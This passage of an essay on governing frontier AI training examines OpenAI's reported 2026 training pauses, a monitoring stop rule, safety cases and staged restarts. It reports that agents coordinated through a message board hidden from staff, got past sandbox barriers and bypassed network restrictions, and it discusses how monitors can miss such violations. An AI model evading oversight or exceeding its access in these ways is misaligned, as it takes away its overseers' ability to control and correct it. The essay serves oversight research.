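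The hold was still in place on 26 August, when Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) appeared. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August.

By then OpenAI had set out a stop rule. It says a monitoring system checks its agents' use of software tools, and any reasoning they write down, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If a serious violation seems likely, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major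 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools after the finding of 7 August.

The rule sensibly defaults to a pause when an alert is unresolved. But it could take an hour for the pause to start, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Oralytics staff could check the number of prompts once a day because the learner made only two decisions per person per day, whereas the hall's thermostat has to take over within a minute. An hour may be fine for an agent confined to a well-sealed test environment but far too long for one that has already left it.

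The monitoring must also detect the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that for months before the July breach, the agents had been working together through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. A 30-minute limit that starts with the first alert would have made no difference during those months.

A second pause followed in September. OpenAI said it was triggered on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round a network restriction (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that involve tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) connects the pause with incidents earlier in the summer.

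The September pause suggests that OpenAI was willing to stop expensive work. It also suggests that the controls in place after the August restart did not prevent every violation, which would be a reason to require better evidence before the next restart. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A gate would set in advance the test results that justify that confidence. For example, the monitoring might have to catch all 59 harmless violations that testers had planted, which would support a claim that it misses fewer than 5% of violations of that kind.

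On 18 August, Fortune pointed out that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate. On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. Such reports can show which weaknesses to fix, but to verify the fixes, outsiders would have to test the new barriers and monitoring themselves and repeat the tests after any major change.

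### A safety case for a training run

A safety case could present the decision to restart as an argument that others can examine. It names an activity and its setting, claims that the activity is acceptably safe there, and gives the reasoning and evidence for that claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

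For a held training run, the claim might be that the next stage of training will not let agents act on outside systems. The argument could be that harm requires both the barriers around the agents and the monitoring to fail. Suppose the barriers fail in one episode in 1,000, the monitoring misses 10% of those failures, and the run has a million episodes. Then agents would get past the barriers in about 1,000 episodes, and the monitoring would miss about 100 of them. This calculation needs evidence for both failure rates and assumes that they stay the same as the model learns. Training could raise both if getting past a barrier helps an agent earn reward.

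Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on safety cases for advanced AI begins too late. It focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release, and the evidence is often that testers found no dangerous behaviour. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, not just because the planes did not crash during tests. A safety case in aviation or nuclear power starts with development and continues until the system goes out of use. For a language model, it would cover the choice of training methods and the organisation doing the training, as well as the final tests.

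This criticism applies strongly to reinforcement learning, where the risky activity can happen during training. A safety case written for release would come too late for an incident during training or evaluation. Feakins and colleagues note that one of the most influential proposals, by Clymer and colleagues, focuses on deployment and mentions only that developers could adapt the approach to decisions about continuing training.

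They also object to dividing the argument into separate cases, such as one for the first phase of training, because decisions in one phase affect the others. Staged permission needs some division of this kind, since nobody can present evidence from a stage that has not happened. Developers could answer much of the objection by keeping one document for the whole life of the model and adding to it at each gate. If a later test disproved an earlier assumption, such as the rate at which the barriers fail, every permission that relied on it would lapse.

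Another danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues connect this with a criticism by the AI researcher Greenblatt, who argues that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. This is fair in principle, but their paper compares methods and does not measure whether safety cases reduce accidents. A case written by the team that wants the run to continue, and read only inside the company, could easily become paper safety.

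### Who decides, and who checks

| | Oralytics | OpenAI's training in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits learning | A university ethics board | OpenAI |
| What outsiders can read first | The registered trial, including the algorithm | The safeguards that OpenAI announced |
| What the learner can do | Send a prompt or not, twice a day | Use software tools in long tasks |
| When people step in | After an automatic email or a daily check | Within an hour of the system picking up a likely serious violation |
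| What outsiders can check later | Published results and code | Reports on the July incident |

Unlike an ethics board that delays a trial, a company that pauses its largest training run loses money. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that there was an "incredible feeling of urgency" to make progress. People under that pressure can still make careful decisions, and OpenAI did pause. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision to restart was careful or hurried unless the company publishes its criteria beforehand.

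Health trials do not have a complete answer either. Even after an ethics board has reviewed the plan and the protection of participants, a learner can do unintended harm through the actions it chooses, as Trella and colleagues point out. A board used to drug trials may know little about update rules. Registration also discourages changes during a trial, which is reasonable when the learner sends toothbrushing prompts but would be a poor rule for a company that has just discovered a security hole.

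Existing rules for advanced AI concentrate on models in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally. It sometimes also covers models deployed inside the company, because they might get around human oversight. A training run can create risks before either kind of deployment. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. To govern training, such requirements would have to specify who may stop a run and what evidence permits it to continue.

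The fields also differ in how well a small run predicts a large one. V1 was a reasonable guide to V2 because the action stayed the same, and where V1's estimates were wrong, each participant's own data could correct them. An error resulted in a few days of unnecessary suggestions. In language-model training, the larger run is meant to produce a more capable model, so the system under test changes with scale. Good results from one model may not carry over to the next, just as a model's behaviour in evaluations may not carry over to real use.

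Small runs are still useful for checking whether the monitoring receives every tool action, whether alerts reach the right people and whether a pause stops all the agents. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If the barriers fail in one episode in 1,000, a run of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of showing no failures, while a run of a million would have about 1,000 failures.

A developer could reduce the gap by dividing the large run into stages. The first stage might have no more episodes and no stronger tools than the largest run already completed under the same safeguards. The developer would then freeze the model, retest both it and the monitoring, and permit a stage twice as long only if both passed. If each stage doubled the total number of episodes, going from 1,000 to a million would take ten decisions, so an outside reviewer could examine each one.
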